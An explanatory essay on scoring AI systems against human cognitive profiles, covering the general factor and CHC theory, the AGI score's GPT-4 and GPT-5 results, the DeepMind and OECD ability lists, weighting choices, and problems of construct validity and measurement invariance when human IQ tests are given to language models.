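# Scoring AI Systems Against Human Cognitive Profiles: Dimensions, Averages and Minimum Thresholds

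## What a cognitive profile is and where the idea comes from

A cognitive profile is a list of a person's or machine's separate scores on several mental abilities. Psychologists have long used such profiles in testing people. Since 2025, several groups of AI researchers have used the format to measure how close AI systems come to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they roughly mean the range and level of ability of an educated adult. They choose about ten abilities, or dimensions, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, test the system on each, and compare the results with human performance. Often they also combine the scores into a single number, called a composite score.

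The profile and the composite can lead to different judgements about how general an AI system is. Suppose a score of 100 is the level of an educated adult. One system scores 72 on all ten dimensions. Another scores 80 on nine and 0 on the tenth, the ability to store new information for later use. Both average 72, so judging whether one is more general requires comparing their profiles.

The second system beats the first on nine of the ten dimensions, but it retains nothing. If its user corrects a mistake on Monday, it will make the same mistake on Tuesday, and however well it reasons, it can't do any job that a person grows into over several weeks. The first system is mediocre throughout but can at least make a start on anything. Both systems average 72, as do countless other profiles, so the average doesn't help in choosing between them. Anyone who has a profile can calculate its average,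 but not the other way around.

Psychologists discard the same information when they report a single IQ figure. For many purposes the loss matters little, because of a regularity in human abilities that took a good deal of testing to establish.

### Many tests and one general factor

A battery of ability tests might ask people to define words, continue a series of numbers, repeat a string of digits and judge whether two drawings show the same object from different angles. After a large sample of people has taken the battery, psychologists calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. At a correlation of 0, a good result on one test goes with no particular result on the other, and at 1, either result predicts the other exactly. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found positive correlations even between tests with little obvious in common, and later researchers have found the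 same in many batteries and populations. People who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation in human samples at about 0.45 to 0.50.

Factor analysis is a way to find a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that would account for the correlations among a much larger number of tests. A test's loading on a factor is how strongly the test depends on that factor. In test batteries given to people, practically every test has a positive loading on the largest factor, which psychologists call the general factor, or *g*.

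A simplified case shows how the size of *g* follows from the correlations. Suppose that a single factor lies behind all the tests and that every test has the same loading on it, λ. Any two tests then correlate at λ², and the factor accounts for a share λ² of the variance in people's scores on each test. With an average correlation of 0.47, λ is about 0.69 and the factor accounts for 47 percent of the variance. Real test batteries don't fit these assumptions exactly, but Ilić and Gignac give a similar figure for people, 40 to 50 percent. At least half of the variance on a typical test therefore comes from narrower abilities and measurement error.

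Researchers still dispute what *g* is. *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* (McGrew, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes psychometric *g*, the factor that comes out of the calculation, from theoretical *g*, a mechanism in the brain that might produce it. The first could exist without the second. The paper compares psychometric *g* to an engine's horsepower, which is a good measure even though no part of the engine is the horsepower. On one such account, different abilities strengthen each other as a child develops, which produces positive correlations without any common cause. Using an IQ score doesn't require settling this dispute, because it depends on the correlations, which are among the best-established findings in psychology.

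### The three levels of CHC theory

Because *g* leaves so much unexplained, psychologists also study the abilities beneath it. The most widely used account of them is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. In a 1993 book, Carroll reanalyzed more than 460 sets of test data and arranged human abilities in three levels. The bottom level consists of narrow abilities, such as induction, the ability to work out the rule behind a set of examples. The middle level consists of broad abilities, of which recent versions of the theory have about 16. One of these is fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. *Intelligence across humans and machines* places induction, quantitative reasoning and general sequential reasoning under it. The top level is *g*.

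The name Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) suggests more agreement between Horn and Carroll than there was. McGrew (2023), who worked with both, describes the union as an arranged marriage in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*. Richard Woodcock, a test author, negotiated the joint label in 1999 because several test publishing projects needed a common vocabulary. Horn thought *g* was a statistical abstraction, not an ability. Carroll defended it, though he granted in later writings that it might turn out to be a mathematical artifact. McGrew now prefers to speak of CHC theories, in the plural.

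This disagreement matters less for AI evaluation than it sounds, because the two sides largely agreed about the middle level of the hierarchy, and AI researchers have taken their dimensions from that level. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which McGrew co-authored, derives a ten-part AGI score from these broad abilities. The disagreement does matter for the composite score, because Horn considered a single figure at the top of the hierarchy a summary of several abilities rather than a measurement of one.

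### Why one number works for people

An IQ figure is a composite of this kind, scaled so that the population average is 100 and the standard deviation 15. It is useful because it helps a psychologist infer abilities outside the test. If ten tests correlate with one another at 0.47, and an eleventh test correlates with each of them at the same level, then the average of the ten correlates with the eleventh at about 0.65. A prediction based on that average is far from certain, but it is much better than one based on the 0.47 from any single test. McGrew and colleagues, who are critical of *g*-centered psychology, accept that *g* is the best single predictor among individual characteristics for a wide variety of outcomes. Few people have a profile like that of the uneven system in the example above. Severe amnesia can produce something similar, but it is rare.

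Even for people, psychologists disagree about how much a single score leaves out. McGrew and colleagues describe two camps. One holds that scores on the broad abilities add next to nothing once the full-scale IQ is known, and that clinicians should stop interpreting them. The other has found that some broad abilities affect reading, writing and mathematics over and above *g*. Both camps fit their models to similar data, and how large an additional effect must be to matter in practice is partly a question of taste.

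### Why the argument does not carry over to machines

AI systems that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Ilić and Gignac analyzed the scores of 591 large language models (systems trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) on 12 tests. The average correlation was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance, well above the human figure. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts that share at 75 percent for 156 models on ten benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems with a scoring rule). Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90 percent for 19 models on five benchmarks. The methods differ somewhat, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but on the face of it a single score should summarize the abilities of machines better than those of people.

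A composite score works well for ranking models against each other on tests like these, but a high composite doesn't show that a model has every ability. The correlations between tests depend only on how the models differ from one another, so adding 50 points to every model's score on one test would leave them all unchanged. This does no harm when the tests are given to people, because the norms come from the same population and the average person is therefore average on every test by construction. That isn't guaranteed for models scored on a human scale. All the models in a sample could be far above people in knowledge and far below them in memory, and still rank in the same order on both.

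Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and has since superseded, full marks in mathematics and zero in long-term memory storage. Its predecessor, GPT-4, also got zero in memory storage. When every model scores zero on a test, the scores don't vary and so can't correlate with scores on other tests, and a factor analyst would have to drop the test. The general factor could then look as strong as ever even though the models lack an entire ability.

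The test batteries in these studies were narrow. Ilić and Gignac had no tests of spatial ability, memory span or processing speed, and they suspected that the similarity of their tests had inflated the general factor. They had also expected to find four broad abilities from CHC theory beneath it, but that model did not yield an interpretable solution. At best, they could recover one group factor that combined knowledge with reading and writing. Different tests can give different results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study of 29 models on HELM, a collection of benchmarks, in which the average correlation was only 0.56 and the analysts found separate factors for comprehension, language modeling and reasoning.

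Psychologists draw people from a natural population, but AI models, as Krakauer points out, are successive products. Their developers train them on overlapping collections of text, design each to improve on the last, and know which benchmarks the public will look at. Later models do better than early ones on everything, which is enough by itself to produce positive correlations. When Krakauer removed the linear effect of release date, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 percent (this component is a close relative of the general factor), so release date explains some of the pattern but far from all of it.

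Krakauer also used four benchmarks to compare separate periods. The share was 92 percent among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64 percent among four models from September 2024 onward, when developers had begun to train models specifically for long chains of reasoning. Four models are too few to establish anything, as he says, and the share stayed above 90 percent when he pooled the models from all periods. The general factor among machines may be weakening as developers specialize, but the objection about levels does not depend on that.

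### Jaggedness

AI researchers knew that machines' abilities were uneven long before they had language models to test. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec remarked that it was comparatively easy to make a computer perform like an adult on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. The usual explanation is that seeing and walking feel effortless to people because natural selection had millions of years to refine them, while mathematics feels hard because it is recent. On this account, how hard people find a task is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine.

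This unevenness is now called jaggedness. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) traces the term to a 2023 study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues of people doing knowledge work, in which the line between tasks that AI could and could not take over did not match how difficult the tasks seemed to people. The paper defines a system as jagged to the extent that its pattern of strengths and weaknesses departs from the human pattern. Unevenness alone cannot be the criterion, because human abilities are uneven too, even when averaged over many people. A system can therefore be far better or far worse than people without being jagged, provided that the gap is the same everywhere. The system that scores 72 throughout is perfectly smooth in this sense. The paper also proposes an index that expresses the degree of jaggedness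 in one number, but like all composites, it does not show where the weaknesses are.

The essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that nobody ever tested Moravec's claim empirically, that it reflects which problems AI researchers thought worth their time, and that it cannot predict which tasks will be hard for AI. The objection is fair if Moravec's remark is treated as a law of nature. It does not apply to jaggedness as Morris and colleagues define it, because their definition describes measured scores without explaining what caused the low scores or predicting how long they will last. If anything, the objection is a further reason to measure each ability rather than guess at it from the others.

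### From benchmarks to profiles

For most of AI's recent history, researchers measured progress by scores on benchmarks. This has become less useful as scores approach the ceiling, because a benchmark then no longer separates good models from better ones and has to be replaced. Adding more benchmarks of the same type helps little, because many of them measure the same thing, as *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* observes of its own ten. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a system may complete a broad task by using its strengths to compensate for a missing ability, so success on the task is weak evidence for any particular ability.

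In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), also from Google DeepMind, argue that good benchmarks exist for problem solving and world knowledge, but few exist for attention, learning, metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking) or social cognition. Many of the good benchmarks are public, so a model may have been trained on the answers. Benchmarks also often lack robust comparisons with people. The researchers propose testing a system on tasks aimed at each of ten faculties, giving the same tasks to a large sample of adults, and plotting where the system falls in the human distribution for each faculty. They hypothesize that a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty, like the second of the two imaginary systems, will fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

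Scoring an AI system against a human cognitive profile requires several decisions, made in order. The evaluator first chooses the dimensions, then the tests for each and the testing conditions, such as which tools the system may use. Next, the evaluator puts machine and human results on one scale. The evaluator can then combine the dimensions into one number, usually with a compensatory rule, which lets strength on one dimension make up for weakness on another, or set a minimum for each dimension, which is a conjunctive rule. Every score contains some error, and both the profile and any pass or fail verdict have to allow for it. After that, the evaluator can report a result and make a claim about general intelligence for others to judge.

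## Choosing the dimensions

A profile cannot show a weakness in an ability that its dimensions leave out. If long-term memory storage had been left out, GPT-5 would have averaged 63 on the other nine dimensions instead of 57 on all ten, and its profile would not have shown that it can't store long-term memories. The choice of dimensions matters as much as any later step, and the main groups have chosen different ones.

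### Three lists and where they come from

Hendrycks and colleagues took ten dimensions from CHC theory: mathematics, general knowledge, reading and writing, speed, on-the-spot reasoning, the processing of images, the processing of sounds, and three aspects of memory (working memory, and the storage and the retrieval of long-term memories). They score each out of 10, so the AGI score runs from 0 to 100, and they equate 100 with AGI. Some dimensions match CHC theory only loosely. General knowledge, for instance, combines two broad abilities that the theory separates, comprehension-knowledge and domain-specific knowledge.

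Burnell and colleagues drew on laboratory experiments, brain imaging, computational models and studies of patients. Patient studies can distinguish abilities that correlations between test scores cannot. If a brain injury destroys one ability and spares another, the two are distinct, even if healthy people who are good at one are nearly always good at the other. Skill learning can be distinguished from fact learning in this way, and the DeepMind taxonomy lists skill learning separately. The taxonomy has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. Problem solving and social cognition are composite faculties, which use several of the basic ones.

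The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a trial version of nine AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. Three concern seeing and acting in the physical world: vision, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence. The other six cover language, problem solving, creativity, social interaction, metacognition (with critical thinking), and knowledge (with learning and memory). Each indicator is a five-level scale, from problems AI solved long ago to full equivalence with people. More than 50 experts worked on the scales over five years. They used formal tests where these existed and relied on their own judgment elsewhere, notably for social interaction and creativity, as the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains.

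The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* puts AI at level 3 for language, creativity, vision, and the combined scale for knowledge, learning and memory, and at level 2 for the other five dimensions. The experts put the steps that AI had already taken at the bottom of each scale and the remaining steps at the top. Current systems therefore land near the middle almost by design, and the ratings don't show that AI is about halfway to human ability. The nine ratings cover the best AI of every type, so together they describe the whole field rather than any existing system. Creativity gets a 3 because of systems like AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and similar games, while language models typically reach 2. The manipulation rating is based on robot arms in factories. An evaluator could still apply the scales to a single system.

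The ratings are also old, describing the state of the art in November 2024. The OECD planned a first update for early 2026 and promised in *From PISA to AI* that the next edition would cover reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. No revised ratings appear to have come out. The project's page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, features a new measure of how exposed occupations are to AI, but no new ratings.

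### What each list leaves out

The lists agree on reasoning, memory, knowledge and vision, though they file them under different headings. They differ most on the following abilities.

| Ability | AGI score | DeepMind taxonomy | OECD indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | One dimension | Not a faculty, but measured throughout | No indicator |
| Metacognition | No dimension | Basic faculty | One indicator, with critical thinking |
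| Social ability | Spread over three dimensions | Composite faculty | One indicator |
| Physical skills | Excluded, apart from moving a pointer | Part of generation | Two indicators |
| Attention | No dimension | Basic faculty | No indicator |
| Learning | Part of memory storage | Basic faculty, separate from memory | One indicator, with knowledge and memory |
| Creativity | No dimension | Not a faculty | One indicator |

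Processing speed makes up a tenth of the AGI score because it is one of the broad abilities in CHC theory. Burnell and colleagues accept that speed is partly cognitive, since it depends on how a system approaches a problem, but it also depends on hardware and the network. They would therefore record response times across all the faculties instead of making speed a separate faculty. This seems better for machines, because the same model can run at different speeds on different computers. GPT-5's 3 points out of 10 for speed partly reflect how OpenAI was running it at the time. Leaving speed out altogether would still be a mistake, because a self-driving car must identify a hazard in time to avoid it.

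Metacognition is missing from the AGI score because CHC theory has no broad ability of that name. The nearest thing is a test of hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods as fact, which is worth 4 points under memory retrieval. It is a poor substitute because a system could earn those points either by storing more facts or by recognizing when it doesn't know. If the questions were hard enough, a system that relied on stored facts would start to state falsehoods. In the OECD ratings, language models reach only level 2 for metacognition because they struggle to evaluate their own knowledge.

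Hendrycks and colleagues spread social ability across several parts of the AGI score. They count cognitive empathy under common sense, recognition of facial expressions under vision, and theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want, under reasoning. Only theory of mind has its own points, 2 out of 100, so a system could be very bad at dealing with people and lose few points. The DeepMind taxonomy would show this weakness as a low score on one of ten faculties. The OECD also has a separate indicator for social ability, but systems with very different profiles can be placed at the same level. GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, and Sony's robot dog AIBO are both at level 2, although GPT-4o has a strong memory for social information and no body, while AIBO has a body, basic perception and much weaker problem solving.

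Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical skills because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and actuators. The OECD includes manipulation and robotics because it wants to compare AI with the abilities people use at work, and much work is physical. Burnell and colleagues classify control of a body or a robot as part of generation, and separate carrying out an action from deciding on it. This separation is useful because a robot may be good at one and bad at the other.

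Creativity divides the groups for a different reason. Burnell and colleagues doubt that anyone can isolate it, because a creative product has to be both new and good, and judgments of what is good vary with the judge and the field. They instead measure abilities that contribute to it, such as producing many distinct ideas. The AGI score also covers that ability in a small way under memory retrieval, with questions such as how many uses a pencil has. The OECD keeps a separate indicator for creativity and relies on expert judgment. Its technical report also includes a draft indicator of consciousness, but the OECD left that out of the published set.

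### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues applied their list to GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025. Each dimension has a maximum of 10.

| Dimension | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (K) | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing (RW) | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics (M) | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning (R) | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory (WM) | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage (MS) | 0 | 0 |
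| Long-term memory retrieval (MR) | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing (V) | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing (A) | 0 | 6 |
| Speed (S) | 3 | 3 |
| **AGI score** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, roughly doubling the score in two years. Of these points, 17 came from reasoning, mathematics, and reading and writing, and another 10 from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored nothing. Storage, retrieval and speed did not improve. Of the 43 points that GPT-5 still lacked, 22 were in the three memory dimensions. Because the largest remaining gap is in a dimension that did not improve, the profile gives less reason than the total score alone to expect another such jump, which would take the score most of the way to 100.

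The 10 points for general knowledge, for example, are divided equally among common sense, science, social science, history and culture. In science, the evaluator tests physics, chemistry and biology. The standard for each is a 5, the top grade, on the Advanced Placement exam, which American high school students take for college credit. A 5 often puts a student at about the 80th percentile of test-takers or above. A system gets 1 point for reaching the standard in one subject and 2 points for reaching it in two or all three. The same rule applies to the five subjects in social science and the four in history. A system could therefore fail six of the twelve subjects in these three areas and still get all 6 points.

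Hendrycks and colleagues cap the points for science because they are looking for an appreciable knowledge of science, not a command of every science. A strong result in chemistry can therefore make up for a weak one in biology. That is reasonable, since few educated adults would get the top grade in all three subjects. Common sense is scored more strictly. A system gets 2 points if it exceeds 85 percent on a benchmark of everyday physics and 80 percent on one of everyday morality, and otherwise gets none. Culture gives 1 point for current affairs and 1 for popular culture, which the evaluator tests partly with pictures and music. GPT-4 got neither of these points, though it got full marks in the rest of this dimension, and GPT-5 got one of them.

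Reasoning is divided less evenly. Induction is worth 4 points, deduction and theory of mind 2 each, and planning and adaptation 1 each. Adaptation here means working out an unstated card-sorting rule when told only "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 lost 2 points on induction and the point for adaptation. Speed consists of ten tests worth 1 point each, and both models scored 3, with the points coming from reading, writing and arithmetic.

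### Has anyone scored a newer model?

In their October 2025 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100 was unlikely within the next year. That year is nearly over, and nobody appears to have published a full rescoring with a 2026 model. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still had scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

There is some indirect evidence. GPT-5.5, a successor to GPT-5, solved 85 percent of the puzzles in the second version of ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzle benchmarks. These puzzles test an ability that the AGI score places under reasoning. GPT-5 lost 3 points there, so better reasoning could add at most 3. GPT-5.5 was also more likely to state wrong answers with confidence, which gives no reason to expect it to earn the 4 points for avoiding hallucination. Neither result can replace running the whole set of tests. Nobody has refuted the prediction,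 but nobody seems to have tried, so the lack of a refutation is weak support for it.

### Equal weights

The AGI score is a weighted average of a system's results on ten dimensions. For each dimension, s is the fraction of the available points that the system earns, and w is the weight, which is always 0.1. The score is 100 times the sum of w × s over the ten dimensions. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable.

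GPT-5's score changes with the dimensions and weights chosen. Doubling the weight of the three memory dimensions, and rescaling all the weights to add up to 1, reduces it from 57 to 50. Doubling the weight of knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics raises it to 66. Dropping speed, as the DeepMind taxonomy would, gives 60. None of these choices is clearly wrong, so the method can't support a claim as precise as GPT-5 being 57 percent of the way to AGI.

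The comparison with GPT-4 is much safer. If no weight is negative, the choice of weights can reverse the order of two systems only when each does better on at least one dimension. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on every dimension, so no such weights could put GPT-4 ahead.

Splitting or merging dimensions also changes the weights, which is easier to overlook. Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics are largely learned at school, and they account for 30 of the 100 points, of which GPT-5 earned 29. Burnell and colleagues treat none of them as a separate faculty. They put knowledge under memory, reading under perception and writing under generation, alongside abilities at which GPT-5 was much weaker. GPT-5's average over their ten faculties might therefore have been lower, but nobody has calculated it, and Burnell and colleagues propose a profile rather than an average.

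Weighting the dimensions equally also gives some individual abilities disproportionate weight. Speed at moving a mouse pointer is worth 1 point, the same as planning, and simple reaction time is worth as much as understanding a long document. Probably no one would choose these values deliberately. They result from giving speed 10 points and dividing them among ten tests.

### Overlapping dimensions

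The ten abilities overlap, although adding their scores treats them as separate. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that advanced mathematics requires reasoning as well as mathematical knowledge, and that following a movie requires vision, hearing and working memory. When one ability contributes to several dimensions, the total counts it several times. A blind professor, for example, would lose the 7 points for visual perception, visual reasoning and spatial scanning, most of the 4 for visual working memory, and some of the points for speed. Few people would conclude that the professor was less generally intelligent. Burnell and colleagues are more cautious, and allow that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently.

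Overlap also makes it harder to tell from the profile what has improved. GPT-5 handled long texts much better than GPT-4, which one might expect to see under working memory. But both models already had the full 2 points for working memory with text, so the improvement appeared under reading. The points GPT-5 gained under working memory all came from images and other media, so someone who looked only at that row would miss the improvement with text.

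The OECD scales have a similar difficulty with hallucination. According to the OECD, the knowledge scale places overcoming hallucination at level 5, the top level, and the language scale also places critical thinking at level 5, but the metacognition scale places critical evaluation of one's own knowledge at level 3. The same weakness is therefore either the last problem AI will overcome or one of the next, depending on the scale. The OECD acknowledges that future versions may need to harmonize these placements.

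Some overlap between dimensions is probably unavoidable. Burnell and colleagues separate learning (acquiring new knowledge) from memory (retaining it). In their examples, a system has a learning problem if it recalls old knowledge perfectly but can't update it, and a memory problem if it acquires a fact but loses it a week later. Yet they concede that evaluators may find the two hard to tell apart, since testing whether a system has learned something usually means asking it later.

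### Abilities that people lack

A list of human abilities has no natural place for abilities that only machines have. Burnell and colleagues mention perception by LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, and direct generation of images. Text is a stranger case, because people take it in through their eyes or fingertips, whereas a language model receives it directly as numerical codes for words and parts of words. This is easier than reading in that the model never has to make out the letters on a page, but it also explains why models have had trouble with spelling. Burnell and colleagues decided to include this ability and to require that an AGI understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on the page.

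The AGI score, by contrast, gives 3 of its 10 points for visual processing to the production of images and short videos. One sample task is to produce a video of somebody typing on a keyboard. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by comparison with a well-educated adult, who can draw, or film a friend at a keyboard, but cannot produce a video by thinking of one. The human standard for these tasks is therefore unclear. GPT-5 earned 2 of its 4 points for vision on them, and none for visual reasoning, which has a clear human standard.

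A test of whether a system has every cognitive ability that people have should not count abilities that people lack. But a description of what the system can do would be misleading without them, so an evaluator can report them beside the human dimensions. Adding them to the same total would let a machine's score for human-level intelligence rise because it can do things that humans cannot.

### The dispute over CHC theory

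Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC theory the most empirically validated model of human cognition. They also cite critics, including Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom, who wrote *Challenges to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory* in 2019. Canivez and Youngstrom are among the researchers who would interpret little beyond the full-scale IQ.

A ten-part profile can still be useful for machines even if critics are right that a person's broad abilities rarely differ much from what general ability would predict. GPT-5's scores for mathematics and memory storage, for example, were as far apart as the scale allows.

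A seemingly more serious limitation is that factor analysis can discover only abilities on which people differ. Practically every healthy adult remembers having had a conversation the day before, and if everyone does this equally well, it produces no correlations and therefore no factor. A list built from differences between people may therefore omit abilities that everyone has but a machine might lack. Hendrycks and colleagues included memory for recent events because CHC theory covers memory tests that people find difficult, but other universal abilities may be missing from their list. The experiments and patient studies behind the DeepMind taxonomy are better suited to finding such abilities.

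### Do the human dimensions exist in machines?

So far, factor analyses of AI models have not reproduced the structure of abilities found in humans. Ilić and Gignac could not recover the broad abilities they expected. In the 2023 study of models on HELM, Ryan Burnell, who later led the DeepMind taxonomy, found a separate factor for reasoning, which appears on all the human lists. He also found a factor for language modeling, or skill at predicting text, which none of those lists include.

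One explanation is that a single cause dominates the results. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies in which many abilities of AI systems correlate strongly with pre-training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a model's initial training. If larger training runs improve everything at once, separate abilities would be hard to detect even if they existed. Another explanation is that the tests were too narrow to reveal them. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need several tests of every dimension and many models that differ on each one, which they do not yet have.

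The human dimensions may not need to exist in machines, since they can serve simply as a list of requirements. An employer who wants a driver with good eyesight and a clean record doesn't need those traits to form two factors among the applicants. Burnell and colleagues take roughly this view, since their taxonomy concerns what a system accomplishes, not how it does so. Hendrycks and colleagues go further by asking whether AI systems possess the narrow abilities that underlie human thought, and they describe the gaps in GPT-5's profile as defects of its cognitive machinery. Evidence about structure matters for that purpose, because a test that measures working memory in people may measure something else in a model, and the factor analyses so far don't rule this out.

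### Practical skills and economic tasks

An evaluator could also list what a system can do in practice instead of scoring its abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues define several kinds of AI this way, separately from AGI. Pandemic AI, for example, could engineer a new pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and Recursive AI could carry out all of AI research and development without people. They expect that some of these could arrive before AGI. A low AGI score is not evidence of safety, because a system with no long-term memory may still be dangerous.

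Lists of economic tasks are instead used to estimate AI's effect on work, and they tend to be very long. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) classified tasks separately for each of 124 countries, because automation affects the same work differently in different places, and produced 2.33 million labels. The OECD gives two reasons for preferring abilities to tasks. A modern economy has thousands or tens of thousands of distinct tasks, too many for anyone to grasp, and most tasks require several abilities, which AI may acquire at different times.

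Economic value is an even worse guide to general intelligence. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues respond that the iPhone has earned billions but is not generally intelligent. They also don't present their score as a predictor of automation. To find out whether a system can handle its invoices, a company would do better to test it on invoices. Burnell and colleagues likewise argue that tests of cognitive ability cannot replace tests of the actual job.

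A 2026 OECD working paper compared AI's level on the nine indicators with the levels each occupation requires, and combined the shortfalls into a gap index. A small gap means AI is close to having the abilities for the job. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, office and administrative support had the smallest total gap, followed by production, food preparation and serving, and sales.

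Food preparation ranks surprisingly near the top, given that the OECD rates AI's manipulation at only level 2. This may be because the work requires little on most of the other scales, so the total shortfall stays small even though AI falls short on the physical skill that matters most. A kitchen still can't use a cook who is unable to handle food, however small the average shortfall. The OECD does not present the index as a forecast of job losses, and it would be unwise to use it as one.

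## Choosing the tests and the conditions of testing

Two groups of researchers tested the working memory of closely related models and got opposite results. In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024) report that GPT-4 Turbo scored higher than 99.9 percent of people on the working memory tests from an adult IQ battery. Hendrycks and colleagues gave its predecessor, GPT-4, a working memory score of 2 out of 10.

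Most of this gap comes from the tests. The IQ battery uses digits, letters and short arithmetic problems, which the researchers typed into the model's input. In the AGI score, text tasks account for only 2 of the 10 points for working memory, and GPT-4 earned both. The other 8 are for tasks with sounds, images or combinations of the two, none of which GPT-4 could process. After choosing a dimension, an evaluator therefore still has to decide which tests will measure it and what the system may use while taking them.

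### Digit recall and construct validity

A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability it is used to measure. It can fall short by covering too little of the ability, as a text-only test of working memory does, or by measuring something else. Digit recall, a standard item in intelligence tests, measures memory in people but probably not in language models.

In the version from the IQ battery, an examiner reads out a string of digits and the examinee repeats it from memory alone. The strings grow from three digits to nine, and most people fail before the end. Only 17.5 percent of those aged 25 to 29 manage nine digits. The test is useful because people's scores vary with their memory capacity.

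A language model asked to repeat a list of digits can refer back to the list while it writes its answer, much as a person could copy the list from a sheet of paper. All ten models that Galatzer-Levy and colleagues tested could repeat nine digits, even Gemini Nano, a small model that did badly on many of the other tests. Nano could repeat only three digits in reverse, and it failed every item that required sorting a mixed string of letters and numbers. A gap of six digits between forward and backward recall occurs in about 1 percent of people. Nano is only one model, but its results are what one would expect if forward recall required only copying.

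### Measurement invariance

To compare people with machines, an evaluator needs a test that measures the same ability in the same way in both groups. This property is measurement invariance, and Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give its standard definition. Write X for the score, ξ for the ability and g for the test-taker's group. The test is invariant if

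F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

for every level of ability y and every group g, where F is the distribution of scores. In other words, test-takers of equal ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they come from.

Nobody can observe ξ directly, so researchers use a model of how scores arise. In a simple one, the score on item i is

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

where α_i reflects how easy the item is, λ_i is its loading on the ability, and ε_i is noise. Researchers estimate these quantities in each group and check whether they agree. Forward digit recall has a positive loading on working memory in people. Among the ten models it would have a loading of zero, because all of them reached nine digits. However much they differed in working memory, this item could not register it.

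Sometimes the loadings agree but the values of α differ. A given score difference within either group then still reflects the same difference in ability, but a machine and a person with equal scores may not have equal ability. Such a test can rank models against each other, but it can't place a model on a human scale, as a cognitive profile must.

Evaluators can change an item so that it is harder to pass by copying. Hendrycks and colleagues ask the system to add a number to a list and then reverse the list. They also use the dual n-back test, in which the test-taker follows a stream of images and sounds and reports when one matches an earlier one. Evaluators could also let people keep the digits in view, which would equalize the conditions, but the test would no longer measure memory in either group. Burnell and colleagues require that people and AI systems get the same instructions, answer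 format and tools. The rule is sensible, but the same task under the same conditions can still make different demands on a person and a machine.

### An IQ battery given to ten models

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues used the fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS-IV), which has norms from a large representative sample of people. They typed its items into prompts for ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Clinical psychologists scored the answers and used the norms for people aged 25 to 29 to convert the scores to the same scale as IQ.

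| Part of the battery | Models tested | Most scores | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | 10 | 132 to 145 | Gemini Flash 114, Gemini Nano 89 |
| Working memory | 10 | 139 to 150 | Gemini Nano 95 |
| Perceptual reasoning | 6 | 50 to 58 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 81 |

Only six models could process the pictures in the perceptual tests. The researchers saw no way to test processing speed faithfully, so they left it out and could not calculate a full-scale IQ. They also had to drop a test in which people arrange blocks by hand.

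Turning a spoken test into typed prompts made it harder for the models in some ways and easier in others. The researchers kept phrases such as "Listen", and some models replied that they were text-based assistants and could not hear. The researchers acknowledge that the models had an advantage on other items because they had the full text available while they answered.

The verbal scores are also doubtful because developers train language models on far more text than anyone could read. Every model scored above the 99th percentile on general information, which includes questions such as who the first president of the United States was. A person who knows that much has probably learned quickly, since people have limited time to read, but a model's score may mostly reflect the amount of text it was trained on.

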